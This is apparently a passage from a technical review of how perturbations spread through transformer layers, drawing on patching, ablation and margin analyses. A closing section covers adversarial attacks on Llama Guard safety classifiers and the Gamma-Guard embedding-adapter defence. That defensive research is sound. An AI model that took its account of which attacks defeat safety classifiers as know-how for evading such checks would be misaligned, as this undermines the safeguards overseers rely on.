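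Faulty code can also make recovery too high. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patches in StableLM-2 1.6B recovered about the full effect or more at every layer, and 1.38 times the full effect on control items. One possible cause is that the code numbered the stored hidden states differently from the layers receiving them. The numbering had been checked only for Llama and Mistral models. The corrected code reads and writes the states at the same point in the model.

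The random patch is needed because almost any disturbance can flip a borderline answer back, as switching off random neurons did in BERT. A layer's recovery is therefore easiest to interpret as its position between the two controls:

(recovery − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

### Where restoring the clean state helps

The table gives Labiosa and colleagues' patching results on GSM8K. The last column is the rank correlation, across layers, between patching recovery and LRD, their measure of how far the average hidden state turns.

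| Model | Ceiling | Best layer for patching | Correlation with LRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% | 1 to 8 | −0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | 1 | −0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85% | 23 | not in the comparison |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | unconfirmed | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | at most 65% | unconfirmed | −0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | unconfirmed | 0.39 |

In Phi-3.5, recovery fell to the baseline at layer 18 of 32. In Llama-3-8B, it stayed above the baseline up to layer 8. The Phi-3.5 results come from 50 pairs and the Llama-3 results from 100. At a recovery rate of 50%, the margins of error are about 14 and 10 percentage points respectively, so small differences between neighbouring layers could be due to chance.

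Qwen2.5-14B peaked later, at layer 23 of 48, where a single patch recovered 82.1% of failures, almost as many as patching all layers. The average was 73.1% in the first third of the layers, 71.1% in the middle third and 42.3% in the last. The worst layer recovered 26.2%, little more than the 20.5% recovered by the random patch. On a scale where the random patch is 0% and patching all layers is 100%, the three thirds averaged about 82%, 78% and 34%. Restoring the clean state halfway up this model therefore worked about as well as restoring it near the bottom.

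The best layers to patch were different for another model and another kind of perturbation. *Lost in Reordering* rearranged the phrases in Hindi and Malayalam versions of GSM8K without changing their meaning, which lowered the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B-it by about 15 points in both languages when it was given no worked examples. Patching the intermediate layers restored the correct reasoning most strongly. Many of the errors came from attaching a quantity to the wrong person or object. A reordered sentence contains only familiar words, so the early layers may have little to repair, and the errors may begin only when the model connects the words. However, Labiosa and colleagues' ceiling of 60% for the base version of this model is a reason to be cautious about the exact layers.

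Patches at different layers also differ in size, because each removes whatever displacement has built up by that layer. When *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) applied corrections of equal size at six layers between 40 and 56, the one at layer 54 helped most. Small corrections can therefore work best late in a model even where removing the whole displacement works best early.

### The most changed layers are not the best ones to restore

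In the two models with both a confirmed ceiling and a correlation, patching tended to recover more answers at layers where LRD was lower (the correlation was −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama-3). If the layers with the largest divergence caused the errors, restoring those layers should have recovered the most answers.

The evidence for this is weaker than the large correlations make it appear. Neighbouring layers have similar values, so the 32 layers provide far fewer than 32 independent observations. Labiosa and colleagues estimate the effective number at 3 to 5, yet they report p-values below 0.001. Two unrelated rankings of three independent points are exactly opposite by chance one time in six, and with five points this happens one time in 120.

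A strong negative correlation is also easy to get when one quantity rises with depth and the other falls, as LRD and patching recovery do in Llama-3. Any other quantity that rises with depth would correlate with recovery in much the same way. If the patching procedure causes part of the fall in recovery, it also causes part of the correlation.

The correlation of −0.88 in Phi-3.5 is harder to explain. LRD starts high and partly fades, with a flat or falling trend over the layers, and patching works best in layers 1 to 8, so the two should correlate positively. The correlation could still be negative if LRD drops right after the embeddings and then rises slightly, because a rank correlation counts small differences as much as large ones. In that case, the value depends partly on small changes in LRD.

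These doubts don't affect the narrower finding that a layer's divergence is a poor guide to whether restoring it helps. In Llama-3, the late layers diverged most, but restoring layer 1 recovered the most answers. Labiosa and colleagues trained small adapters at the same layers and found that divergence was an equally poor guide to where the adapters helped.

### How an early cause fits with a late separation

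Labiosa and colleagues also looked for the layers at which failing inputs start to differ from surviving ones. At each layer, they computed Cohen's d:

d = (mean LRD of failing inputs − mean LRD of surviving inputs) / standard deviation

In Phi-3.5, d stayed near 0 in the early layers for most kinds of noise, rose in layers 20 to 27 and peaked in layers 28 to 32. In the other four models, d was also largest in deep layers. The decision layers of Phi-3.5 are therefore roughly its last five, well after the layers where patching works best.

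Even there, the LRDs of failing and surviving inputs overlap heavily. The peak was 0.4 to 0.6 for most noise and about 0.9 for homophones. If LRD is normally distributed, a value of 0.5 means a randomly chosen failing input has a higher LRD than a surviving one about 64% of the time. For homophones, this happens about 74% of the time.

Restoring the state at an early layer can prevent a wrong answer even if the inputs that fail and those that survive become distinguishable only at later layers. Suppose every perturbed input has a displacement of the same size at layer 1. The displacement then grows by 10% per layer in the inputs that will fail and shrinks by 5% per layer in those that will survive. After 30 more layers, it is 17 times its original size in the first group and about a fifth of its original size in the second. Removing the displacement at layer 1 would prevent every failure,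 even though its size there doesn't distinguish the two groups. Real displacements also differ in direction, which the average LRD captures poorly.

Garg and Beck found another reason why late layers are harder to repair, which is that the effect of the corruption has moved to other positions by then. They patched corrupted and uncorrupted positions separately and measured how much each patch changed the correct answer's logit. Their clearest results come from a 10-layer Transformer with 4 million parameters and no MLPs, which they trained to continue number sequences. At the first layer, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of patching an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching uncorrupted positions had more effect, and patching corrupted ones had almost none. Patching the position where the model predicts its answer eventually had 17 times the effect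 of patching other uncorrupted positions.

The same shift occurred in pretrained language models, although its depth varied with the task. Garg and Beck studied five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on science questions, reading comprehension and common-sense questions. The effect of a misspelled word starts at that word, then moves to the rest of the text and finally to the prediction. A patch to the misspelled word alone therefore has to come before the effect moves on. Garg and Beck measured the absolute change in the logit, which shows where a patch has an effect but not whether it helps.

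Removing four, six or all eight heads in one layer left the small model's accuracy close to normal on average, so its accuracy did not depend on a few heads. Most of the effect of a clean patch in the first layer passed upwards through the residual path, where later attention sublayers could still use it.

Whether failures can be distinguished from successes only in late layers also depends on the measure. Garg and Beck trained a linear classifier to predict failure from the first layer's hidden state for the corrupted prompt. Its AUC averaged 0.78 across models, tasks, and kinds and levels of corruption. Flagging the 10% of inputs with the highest predicted risk caught 2.6 times as many failures as flagging 10% at random.

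The classifier's success is consistent with the near-zero values of d in the early layers of Phi-3.5. LRD reduces the difference between two runs to a single angle, while the classifier can use every dimension of the corrupted run's hidden state. The classifier may also detect signs that a question is difficult, even without corruption. Its success therefore does not show that the answer is already determined at the first layer, but it does mean that which layers count as "decision layers" depends on the measure as well as the model.

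### Localised, distributed or entangled

Han and colleagues found a clearer difference between models. For each model, they took the first 60 flipped GSM8K problems and, at each layer, restored the clean hidden states at the token positions where the two versions differed. This recovered 43 of the 60 failures in Llama-3-8B, 3 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B.

In a second test, Han and colleagues set the output of one attention or MLP sublayer to zero, instead of restoring it, and checked whether the correct answer returned. In Mistral, zeroing an attention sublayer brought back the correct answer at one or more layers for 27 of the 60 failures, and zeroing an MLP did so for 21. In Qwen, the counts were 24 for attention and 29 for MLPs. They conclude that the failures are mainly caused by attention in Mistral and by MLPs in Qwen.

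They turn these results into three labels:

- Failures are "localised" if patching recovers more than half of them, as in Llama-3.
- They are "distributed" if patching recovers fewer than a tenth and zeroing attention recovers more than zeroing MLPs, as in Mistral.
- They are "entangled" if patching recovers fewer than a tenth and zeroing MLPs recovers more, as in Qwen.

The difference between "distributed" and "entangled" depends on only six problems in Mistral and five in Qwen. If the counts came from separate samples of 60 problems, both differences would be about one standard error, which is well within chance. But both tests used the same 60 problems, so a proper comparison requires knowing which problems each test recovered.

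The ablation counts also lack a baseline for recoveries by chance. A problem counted as recovered if zeroing worked at any one of 28 or 32 layers, so it had many opportunities to recover by chance. In Mistral, zeroing an attention sublayer restored the answer at an average of 1.13 of 32 layers per problem, or 3.5% of attempts, compared with 2.4% for MLPs. In Llama-3, zeroing an MLP recovered 46 problems and succeeded in about 15% of attempts.

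The depth at which ablation first works may also be partly due to chance. For attention in Qwen, the first successful layer was 5.2 on average. The recovered problems averaged 4.4 successful layers each, and scattering that many at random over 28 layers would also put the first one around layer 5, so the low average may not indicate an early cause.

Zeroing an MLP recovered more failures than patching in clean states in all three models (46 against 43 in Llama-3, 21 against 3 in Mistral and 29 against 0 in Qwen). This is odd, because zeroing destroys information while patching restores the correct information. Many of the recoveries from zeroing may be borderline answers that flipped after a disturbance, or the patches in Mistral and Qwen may not have worked as intended.

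Another reason to doubt the patches is that patching the earliest layers should recover many failures even if the later damage is spread across the whole model. If the clean and perturbed prompts line up token for token, restoring every differing position directly after the embedding layer turns the perturbed input into the clean one, so the correct answer must return. One layer later, the perturbation has only begun to spread to other positions. Changing "$5" to "5 dollars" breaks the alignment, and such number edits caused about two thirds of all the flips in each model. But poor alignment alone would not explain why patching worked so well in Llama-3.

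Labiosa and colleagues' controls are consistent with this. Their all-layer patch, which serves as a ceiling, recovered 90% of failures in Llama-3 but only 67% in Qwen2.5-7B and at most 65% in Mistral, with large variation between runs. Llama-3 is thus the easiest of the three to patch even when the patch covers every layer and doesn't depend on finding the right location. Han and colleagues report neither a ceiling nor a floor. Their near-zero recoveries are far below the ceilings of about 65% in Labiosa and colleagues' study, so a similar ceiling would not account for the whole gap.

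The comparison is indirect because Han and colleagues changed names and number formats instead of adding noise, and used version 0.2 of Mistral, not 0.3. But failures in the Qwen family are not always "entangled", since patching one layer of Qwen2.5-14B recovered up to 82.1% of failures caused by typos.

A weak result from patching a single layer could mean that the failure is spread across layers, or that it is local and the patch missed it. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* lists tests that could distinguish the two, including patching several consecutive layers and running ablations that insert states from other inputs instead of zeros. Until someone runs these tests with both controls, "localised" is a reasonable description of many Llama-3 failures, but the other two labels mostly mean that patching did not work.

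### Damaging one layer of a clean run

The reverse experiment starts from a clean input and damages the model at a chosen depth. If early errors do more harm because they pass through more layers, damaging an early layer should reduce accuracy more than damaging a late layer by the same amount.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) adds random noise to the activations of each layer and finds the smallest noise level that reduces a linear classifier's accuracy below 60%, on a task where chance is 50%. The classifier reads the same layer that receives the noise, so the test shows how firmly a layer encodes information but not whether later layers would repair or worsen the damage. Late layers often withstood even the strongest noise in the standard range. This may be partly because the noise has a fixed absolute size, while hidden states usually have larger norms in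 later layers.

Two studies from overlapping groups at the University of South Carolina measure how damage to different layers affects a model's answers, and their results for the early layers conflict. Both compare damaged models with people who have aphasia, a loss of language ability after a stroke or other brain injury. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund et al., 2026) reports that the model withstood damage to layers 1 to 5 better than damage elsewhere. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan et al., 2026) found the early layers the most fragile. In its picture-naming test, average accuracy was 20.2% with damage to the first of 40 layers and 71.9% with damage to the last.

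An obvious explanation would be that one study damaged weights and the other activations, but both damaged weights. They used the same model, LLaVA-1.6 with the 13-billion-parameter language model Vicuna, and the same formula:

w′ = w(1 + ε), with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

σ ranged from 0 to 1.9 in the study by Fridriksson and colleagues and from 1.1 to 2.0 in the one by Yang and colleagues. This difference alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Mild damage causes few errors at any depth, so including it should narrow the gap between early and late layers, not reverse it.

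The handling of complete failures is a more likely cause. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, damage to the first ten layers mostly left the model unable to name the picture at all. Before comparing the model's errors with patients' brain lesions, Fridriksson and colleagues dropped every condition in which the model failed this way in more than 95% of its responses, along with conditions that had almost no errors or only one type of error. Of 7,200 damaged models, about 2,000 remained for each task. If the comparison between layers also used only the remaining conditions, it left out many of the cases in which damage to early layers was most severe.

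The two studies may also have damaged different parts of each layer. Yang and colleagues altered the attention, MLP and normalisation weights together, whereas Fridriksson and colleagues say they mainly targeted the attention weights. If early MLPs are fragile, that could explain part of the difference.

Yang and colleagues' result is the better supported of the two on this point. They repeated each of 4,000 conditions with 50 random seeds and tested only pictures that the undamaged model had classified correctly. But their damage to the weights is very different from a typo. About 18% of the altered weights change sign at σ = 1.1, and about 31% at σ = 2.0. The altered weights also affect every token that passes through the layer, while a typo at first displaces only a few. Early layers could be fragile under such damage because later layers amplify their errors, or because no later layer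 can perform the same computation. An experiment closer to the effect of a typo would displace the hidden states of a few tokens at one layer, using the same fraction of their norm at every depth, and count the wrong answers.

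## When an internal difference changes the answer

Even displacements of the same relative size at the same layer can have different effects, because the answer also depends on their direction. This is easiest to see at the final readout, which computes each option's logit as a dot product, zᵢ = uᵢ · h, where h is the final hidden state after normalisation and uᵢ is a fixed vector for option i. For a question that the model answers correctly in the clean run, the clean margin is the logit of the correct option y minus that of its nearest rival:

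M = z_y − max zⱼ, over all wrong options j

A displacement d in the final state changes the gap between the correct option and rival j by (u_y − uⱼ) · d.

A change in the final state can flip the answer only if it moves the state towards the rival option. In a two-dimensional picture, each possible final state is a point, and a vertical line separates the states where the correct option has the higher logit, on the right, from those where the rival does, on the left. The logit gap is the horizontal distance from the line, so a clean state 3 units to the right has a margin of 3. Moving it 10 units straight up leaves the margin at 3. Moving it 4 units to the left instead reduces the margin to −1 and changes the answer, while moving it 4 units to the right raises the margin to 7.

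With more than two options, each rival has its own line, and a displacement that runs parallel to one may cross another. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, proves how far the logits have to move for any rival to win. If the correct logit falls by a and a rival's rises by b, the rival can overtake it only if a + b is at least M. If Δ is the vector of all logit changes, a + b is at most √2‖Δ‖, so a changed answer requires

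M ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

With a margin of 3, the answer therefore cannot change unless the logits move by at least 2.1. Larger moves may also leave the answer unchanged, as happens when every logit rises by 10.

Measurements on language models confirm that an answer is more likely to change when its margin is small. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), six models answered altered French questions, and correct answers turned wrong most often in the quarter of questions with the smallest original margins. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) examined rounding errors and found that the margin differed about 150-fold between steps where the chosen token changed and steps where it did not. The size of the hidden-state difference did not distinguish the two groups.

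A model can also keep its answer when its internal states change a lot. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) wrote misleading text over images and showed them to Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model. The model kept its answer in about 81% of trials, although the average cosine similarity between clean and perturbed states fell to 0.866, compared with about 0.99 when they shifted the image. The answer rate and the similarity are not fully comparable because the similarity comes from open-ended prompts and the answers from multiple-choice prompts, under which the states moved less.

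The drawing applies directly only to the final state. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. For prompts with one-token answers, the region most closely tied to the prediction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, out of thousands. Disturbing the remaining dimensions still changed what the models generated. A displacement that wouldn't change the answer in the final state can therefore change it in an earlier layer, because later layers may turn it towards a rival token.

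### Predicting which rewrites fail

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, by Zhibo Hu and colleagues, is the most detailed test of these ideas in language models. They tested Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B on 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each with six kinds of published rewrite. Some rewrites added distracting information, and others changed the sentence structure, for example to "It was Curie who discovered radium". Qwen answered 399 of the original questions correctly, and Gemma answered 428. Rewriting these questions turned 8.1% of Qwen's answers and 7.2% of Gemma's from correct to wrong.

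Hu and colleagues first tried to predict these failures from the middle of Qwen. For each rival j, they estimated the new logit gap as

mⱼ + gⱼ · d

where mⱼ is the clean gap, d is the displacement of the last prompt position halfway up the model, and gⱼ is the gradient of the gap with respect to the clean hidden state there. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses the same kind of approximation to relate two prompts with the same meaning. The estimate's AUC was only 0.683, compared with 0.869 for the clean margin alone, and it almost never predicted that a rival would overtake the correct option. A linear rule can fail over so many layers, and this one also leaves out the displacement at every other position.

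They then combined three measurements in a logistic regression: the clean margin, the size of the displacement entering a group of layers, and the gain across those layers. The group was layers 52 to 54 of 64 in Qwen and 38 to 45 of 60 in Gemma. For the MMLU results, they tested the regression on questions and kinds of rewrite absent from its training data. They also applied the trained regression to new rewrites of ReClor, a set of logical reading-comprehension questions.

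| Model and questions | Failing rewrites | AUC, margin alone | AUC, all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 193 of 2,394 | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU | 185 of 2,568 | 0.787 | 0.910 |
| Qwen3-32B, ReClor | 15 of 604 | 0.956 | 0.926 |
| Gemma 4 31B, ReClor | 14 of 680 | not reported | 0.934 |

The MMLU scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because Hu and colleagues chose the layers by scanning the same data. In Qwen, the AUC was 0.877 when the group of layers ended at layer 48, peaked when it ended at layer 54, and fell to 0.916 when it ended at layer 56. On ReClor, the margin alone did better in Qwen than all three measurements, and the regression predicted an average failure rate of 10.0% when the true rate was 2.5%. Replacing the gain with the size of the outgoing displacement raised the AUC to 0.978, but Hu and colleagues tried this only after seeing the first result.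 These differences are all imprecise because there were only 15 failures.

Some rewrites may also have changed the question. A strict AI-assisted check of 100 sampled questions rejected every rewrite of three kinds, including both kinds that used the "It was Curie" construction. This does not seem to explain the prediction results, because the AUC was 0.953 for rewrites that passed the check and 0.961 for those that failed. The check was preliminary, and these questions overlapped the regression's training data.

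Displacement and gain contain information that the margin lacks. For 92 questions, Qwen failed on some rewrites but not others, even though the clean margin was the same for every rewrite of a question. When a failing rewrite was paired with a non-failing rewrite of the same question, the failing one had the larger incoming displacement in 68% of pairs and the larger gain in 78%.

Displacements can also grow in rewrites that survive. Hu and colleagues later used the regression to search for risky rewrites of 241 new MMLU questions, without looking at Qwen's answers to them. Average gain across layers 52 to 54 was 1.80 for the rewrites that failed and 1.58 for those that survived. The two groups differed more in their clean margins, which were 6.1 for failures and 10.8 for survivors.

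### Splitting the displacement by direction

The gain combines two changes. A group of layers can stretch or shrink the displacement it receives, and it can add a new displacement at a right angle to it. Let d_in be the displacement entering the layers and d_out the one leaving them. Projecting d_out onto d_in gives

d_out = (1 + q) d_in + r

where r is perpendicular to d_in. The number q is the fraction by which the original displacement has grown, and is negative if it has shrunk. Writing ρ for ‖r‖ / ‖d_in‖, Pythagoras' theorem gives

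‖d_out‖² = (1 + q)² ‖d_in‖² + ρ² ‖d_in‖²

and dividing by ‖d_in‖² gives the squared gain:

G² = (1 + q)² + ρ²

This is exact for any displacement, unlike the linear version of the layer-by-layer recursion. If q = −0.2 and ρ = 0.8, then G² = 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 and G is about 1.13. The layers have removed a fifth of the original displacement, but the total displacement is still about 13% larger than the original.

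Two displacements with this gain can have opposite effects on the margin. In the drawing, suppose the clean state is 0.5 units to the right of the line and the incoming displacement points straight up with length 1. The layers shorten it to 0.8 and add a perpendicular displacement of 0.8, so the gain is 1.13 whether the added part points right or left. The margin rises to 1.3 if it points right, but falls to −0.3 and the answer changes if it points left.

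A shrinking displacement can also change the answer. With q = −0.9 and ρ = 0.6, the gain is only about 0.61. But if the perpendicular part points left, it moves the state 0.6 units towards the rival, enough to use up a margin of 0.5. (For simplicity, these examples treat the clean state as fixed and the logit gap as linear.)

Hu and colleagues applied this split to 54 questions that each had both failing and surviving rewrites. Across layers 52 to 54 of Qwen, G² was on average 0.441 higher for the failing rewrites than for the surviving ones, and ρ² was 0.384 higher. About 87% of the extra squared gain therefore came from the new, perpendicular part. Across layers 54 to 56, ρ² was slightly lower for the failing rewrites, so the difference did not keep growing towards the output.

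### Changing the direction while keeping the size

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Hu and colleagues edited the state at the last prompt position at layer 54 of Qwen. They took pairs of rewrites of the same question, one failing and one surviving, and swapped their perpendicular directions. They kept q, ρ and the gain the same, up to rounding error.

Of 44 failing rewrites, 33 (75%) became correct. Swapping in random perpendicular directions repaired about 39%, probably because this also removed the harmful direction. In the reverse test, directions from failing rewrites made 34% of surviving rewrites fail, compared with about 1% for random directions. On ReClor, the swap repaired five of seven failures and caused two of seven survivors to fail. The later layers therefore respond to the direction, although, as with patching, real rewrites may never produce such states.

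A test with equal-sized corrections had a similar result. In 72 failing cases, Hu and colleagues moved the layer-54 state halfway to its clean version, which repaired 51% of the failures. Random movements of the same length repaired 3%. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), which studies patches that restore correct reasoning, also reports that the success rate fell to 20.7% when the patched state kept its length but had a random direction.

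In Gemma, Hu and colleagues tested whether shrinking the displacement is enough to repair the answer. They edited layer 38 and let the model compute layer 45 as usual. Each edit used either a correction direction from another question or its mirror image, which moves the state equally far and leaves it equally close to the clean state. On failing rewrites, with directions taken from other kinds of rewrite, the mirror images reduced the displacement at layer 45 by 2.2 on average and the originals by 0.9. The mirror images repaired the answer in 3 of 96 attempts and the originals in 5 of 96. These counts are too small to rank the two edits, but they show no clear gain in correct answers from the greater reduction in displacement.

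Direction also matters in other models, but it affects how much a perturbation later grows, which complicates the comparison. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, either rotated the hidden states of Pythia-410M or changed their length, moving them the same distance in both cases. At a distance of 1, rotation raised the loss by 0.368 and changes in length raised it by 0.009. This is unsurprising because normalisation largely removes changes in length. But on a test of subject-verb agreement at a distance of 5, changes in length lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points and rotations by only 1.6, so which change does more harm depends on the task. The displacements also became unequal after the edited layers. By the last layer, the displacement from rotation was about three times as large, so part of the difference in loss may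 come from growth.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated hidden states in the early layers of six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Rotations below a threshold had little effect on the second-to-last layer. The threshold was lower along directions for single concepts, such as gender or wealth, than along mixtures of two concepts. The difference was modest. Their fitted exponent of about 2.3 implies that, for two equally sensitive directions, a rotation along an even mixture has to be about 5% larger to reach the threshold than a rotation along either direction alone. They measured how far the later hidden states moved and did not test whether the models' answers became wrong.

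A direction can also make one output more likely and another of the same kind less likely. Hu and colleagues gave Qwen hints towards particular answers and selected written reasoning that did not acknowledge the hint. Keeping that reasoning fixed, they added only the perpendicular part of the displacement caused by the hint. They expected this to make the hinted answer more likely on average, but the answer became more likely in 27 problems and less likely in 55. A linear estimate correctly predicted the sign of this change in 73 of the 82 problems. They adopted sign prediction as the measure only after the original test had failed, so this result needs an independent test.

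### Correcting one attention output

Hu and colleagues next looked for a single part of Qwen that would repair failures if corrected. They considered the attention and MLP outputs of layers 53 and 54 at the last prompt position. The correction is an ordinary activation patch, which adds the clean-minus-rewrite difference to the output.

Their first attempt failed. They selected the output with the largest average effect over all rewrites, whether or not the rewrite caused an error, and tested it on ReClor questions not used in the selection. Compared with random corrections, the average effect was indistinguishable from zero for all three kinds of rewrite. The correction reduced the displacement leaving layer 54 by about 10% but repaired none of the three failures in the test.

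The average hid effects in opposite directions. In the selection data, correcting the attention output of layer 54 tended to help surviving rewrites that had lowered the margin and hurt those that had raised it. In the drawing, some rewrites had moved the state to the right, away from the rival, and the correction moved it back.

Hu and colleagues therefore changed the selection rule to consider only failing rewrites, which led them to choose the attention output of layer 54. They committed to this output before testing it on 250 new ReClor questions. The correction repaired 13 of 27 failures, while 108 random corrections of the same size repaired none. Testing on new questions gives better evidence than testing on the failures used to choose the output, but the new rule measures a narrower effect than the old one. Over all rewrites, the average effect was still indistinguishable from zero.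 Each kind of rewrite also had only 6 to 11 failures, fewer than the 20 they had set as their minimum for firm conclusions.

### The same rewrite with reordered options

The correction might work simply by pushing Qwen towards a letter. If the correct option is B, the clean attention output may contain a general signal for "B" that has little to do with the question. In a small check, Hu and colleagues relabelled the options in 13 cases but took the correction from the old layout. In one case, the correction restored the old letter, D, although the correct option was now B, so a general letter signal is a serious possibility.

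They then presented each question and its rewrites with the options in four different orders, and analysed only questions that Qwen answered correctly in all four. This gave 37 failures from 32 rewrites of 23 questions. For each failure, they compared the question's own correction with corrections of the same size in other directions:

| Direction of the correction | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
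| Own clean-minus-rewrite direction | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| From another question with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 (7%) |
| From another question with a different correct letter | 4 of 148 (3%) |
| Random | 0 of 148 |

Directions from questions with the same letter did better than random ones, so a general letter signal may contribute to the repairs. But such a signal cannot easily explain why the question's own direction succeeded much more often. The 148 attempts are not independent, because each failure contributes four of them.

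Of the 32 failing rewrites, 28 failed in only one of the four option orders, three failed in two and one failed in three. If these rewrites had made the questions unanswerable, they should have failed in more of the orders. Changing the order of the options can itself be a strong perturbation. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), four models gave consistent answers only 41% of the time on average when the options changed order, compared with 91% for paraphrases, though some of the questions asked for opinions or values.

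The result is also evidence against a single "failure direction" that researchers could find once and remove from every input. Hu and colleagues computed a new clean-minus-rewrite direction for each order and did not test whether a direction computed for one order works for others. Their method cannot be used directly as a defence because it needs the clean question, which a defender doesn't have.

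### What this means for growth across layers

Growth, the first step of the three-step explanation, is not enough to cause an error, because the displacements of surviving rewrites also grew by more than half on average in Hu and colleagues' search. Growth is not necessary either. Changing the direction at layer 54 turned correct answers into wrong ones without enlarging the displacement, and the example with a gain of 0.61 shows how a shrinking displacement can do the same. Neither the gain nor the amplification index shows whether the rival is catching up.

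Growth in the displacement still raises the risk of a changed answer, because a larger displacement in the same direction moves further towards the rival. Failing rewrites usually had the higher gain. But the answer changes only when the displacement's effect on the logits exceeds the clean margin for at least one rival. Early denoising still makes sense under this account, because it also removes any part of the displacement that would later point towards a rival.

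## Removing noise from the input and the first layers

A denoiser has fewer positions to correct if it acts early. Suppose a typo changes token 10 of a 60-token problem without changing the number of tokens. At the embedding layer of a generative model, only position 10 is displaced. After the first attention sublayer, all 51 positions from 10 to 60 can be displaced, and a denoiser there would have to correct each of them. The patching results for Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5 fit this argument, since restoring the clean state in the first layers recovered the most answers.

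A patch copies from a clean run, but a denoiser has to recognise noise from the perturbed input alone. It also has to leave clean inputs intact. Recognising noise is hardest at the embedding layer, because each vector there carries no information about the surrounding words. In a film review, "terrific" has the same embedding whether the reviewer wrote it or an attacker substituted it for "good". Only the context can show that the word doesn't belong, but the model brings in context through attention, which also spreads the displacement.

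Repairing the first layers may do little harm to a model's handling of clean inputs, at least in one safety classifier. Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that the heads that mattered most for clean text in Llama Guard 2 on ToxiGen clustered in layers 7 to 14, well above the vulnerable heads in the first two layers.

### An embedding adapter derived from a layer-wise analysis

In *Gamma-Guard*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed all three steps of the explanation together and built a defence on them. They studied Llama Guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe. When they plotted the hidden states of original and attacked prompts along three principal components, the two groups already differed at the embeddings and were further apart at layer 32. They then computed the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" at each layer. These coincided for original and attacked prompts up to layer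 27 and diverged in the last five layers. Attention maps for the attacked prompts looked more diffuse. They concluded that the most efficient place to intervene is before layer 27, ideally at the embedding layer.

That conclusion goes further than the analysis supports. Two plots with separate axes do not measure gain. The curves may coincide up to layer 27 because the displacement does not yet affect the answer, or because the readout cannot decode the earlier layers. Neither explanation implies that correcting at the embeddings works better than correcting at layer 20.

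Their adapter changes each embedding x to

x̃ = x + γ W₂ σ(W₁x)

where W₁ reduces the 4,096 numbers per token to 512, σ is a ReLU and W₂ expands the result again. The learned scale γ starts near zero, so training begins with the original guard's behaviour. A second component adds a correction between −1 and 1 to the attention scores in selected layers. In the earlier ten-token example, where the relevant token's score fell from 4 to 2, adding 1 to that score and subtracting 1 from the others would return its weight from 0.45 to 0.86.

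Lv and colleagues trained only these added parts, using 300 original and 300 attacked examples from the three benchmarks they also used for testing. The loss penalizes differences between the adapted guard's predictions and the original guard's. This can help on attacked examples only if the target is the original guard's prediction on the clean version, but Lv and colleagues don't state whether it is.

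The table gives accuracy averaged over 12 kinds of attack, with 100 examples per attack:

| Guard and benchmark | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence | Clean, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, BeaverTails | 2.8% | 94.2% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3, XSTest | 2.0% | 92.3% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3, AdvBench | 22.2% | 86.8% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 2, BeaverTails | 5.2% | 95.1% | 94% |
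| Llama Guard 2, XSTest | 14.8% | 84.4% | 94% |
| Llama Guard 2, AdvBench | 1.0% | 77.8% | 94% |

Without the defence, accuracy on clean text was 100% in every case. This was guaranteed for Llama Guard 3, because examples were included only if three labels agreed, and one of those labels was its own. An existing defence that Lv and colleagues adapted for comparison averaged 69% to 72% accuracy on attacked text with Llama Guard 3.

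Without the attention correction, the embedding adapter gave Llama Guard 3 an accuracy of 58% to 72% under five attacks on BeaverTails, compared with 0% to 18% for the undefended guard. Its accuracy on clean text was 94%. Adding the attention correction at every fifth layer raised accuracy under attack to between 94% and 98% but lowered accuracy on clean text to 92%. The embedding adapter therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain under attack, and the attention corrections throughout the stack account for the rest.

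The embedding adapter probably does not remove noise in the sense of the three-step explanation. It processes each token's embedding separately, and in Llama models that embedding does not depend on position, so a token gets the same correction wherever it appears. After training, the adapter is equivalent to a new embedding table. It can weaken odd tokens that are typical of adversarial suffixes, but it cannot treat a substituted synonym differently from the same word in clean text. Yet accuracy under TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, rose from 0% to 66%.

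Part of this gain may have come from borderline texts whose classification almost any disturbance would correct, as random dropout did in BERT. Testing Llama Guard with random changes to the embeddings, equal in size to the adapter's, would have provided a baseline.

With the full defence, Llama Guard 3 was more accurate on BeaverTails under seven of the 12 attacks than on clean text, reaching 100% under two of them. A perfect denoiser would restore the clean embeddings, which would only return accuracy to the clean level of 92%. The adapted guard may have learned to recognise traces of an attack, or it may have shifted towards one label. Separate results for safe and unsafe text would help to distinguish these explanations, but Lv and colleagues give only overall accuracy.

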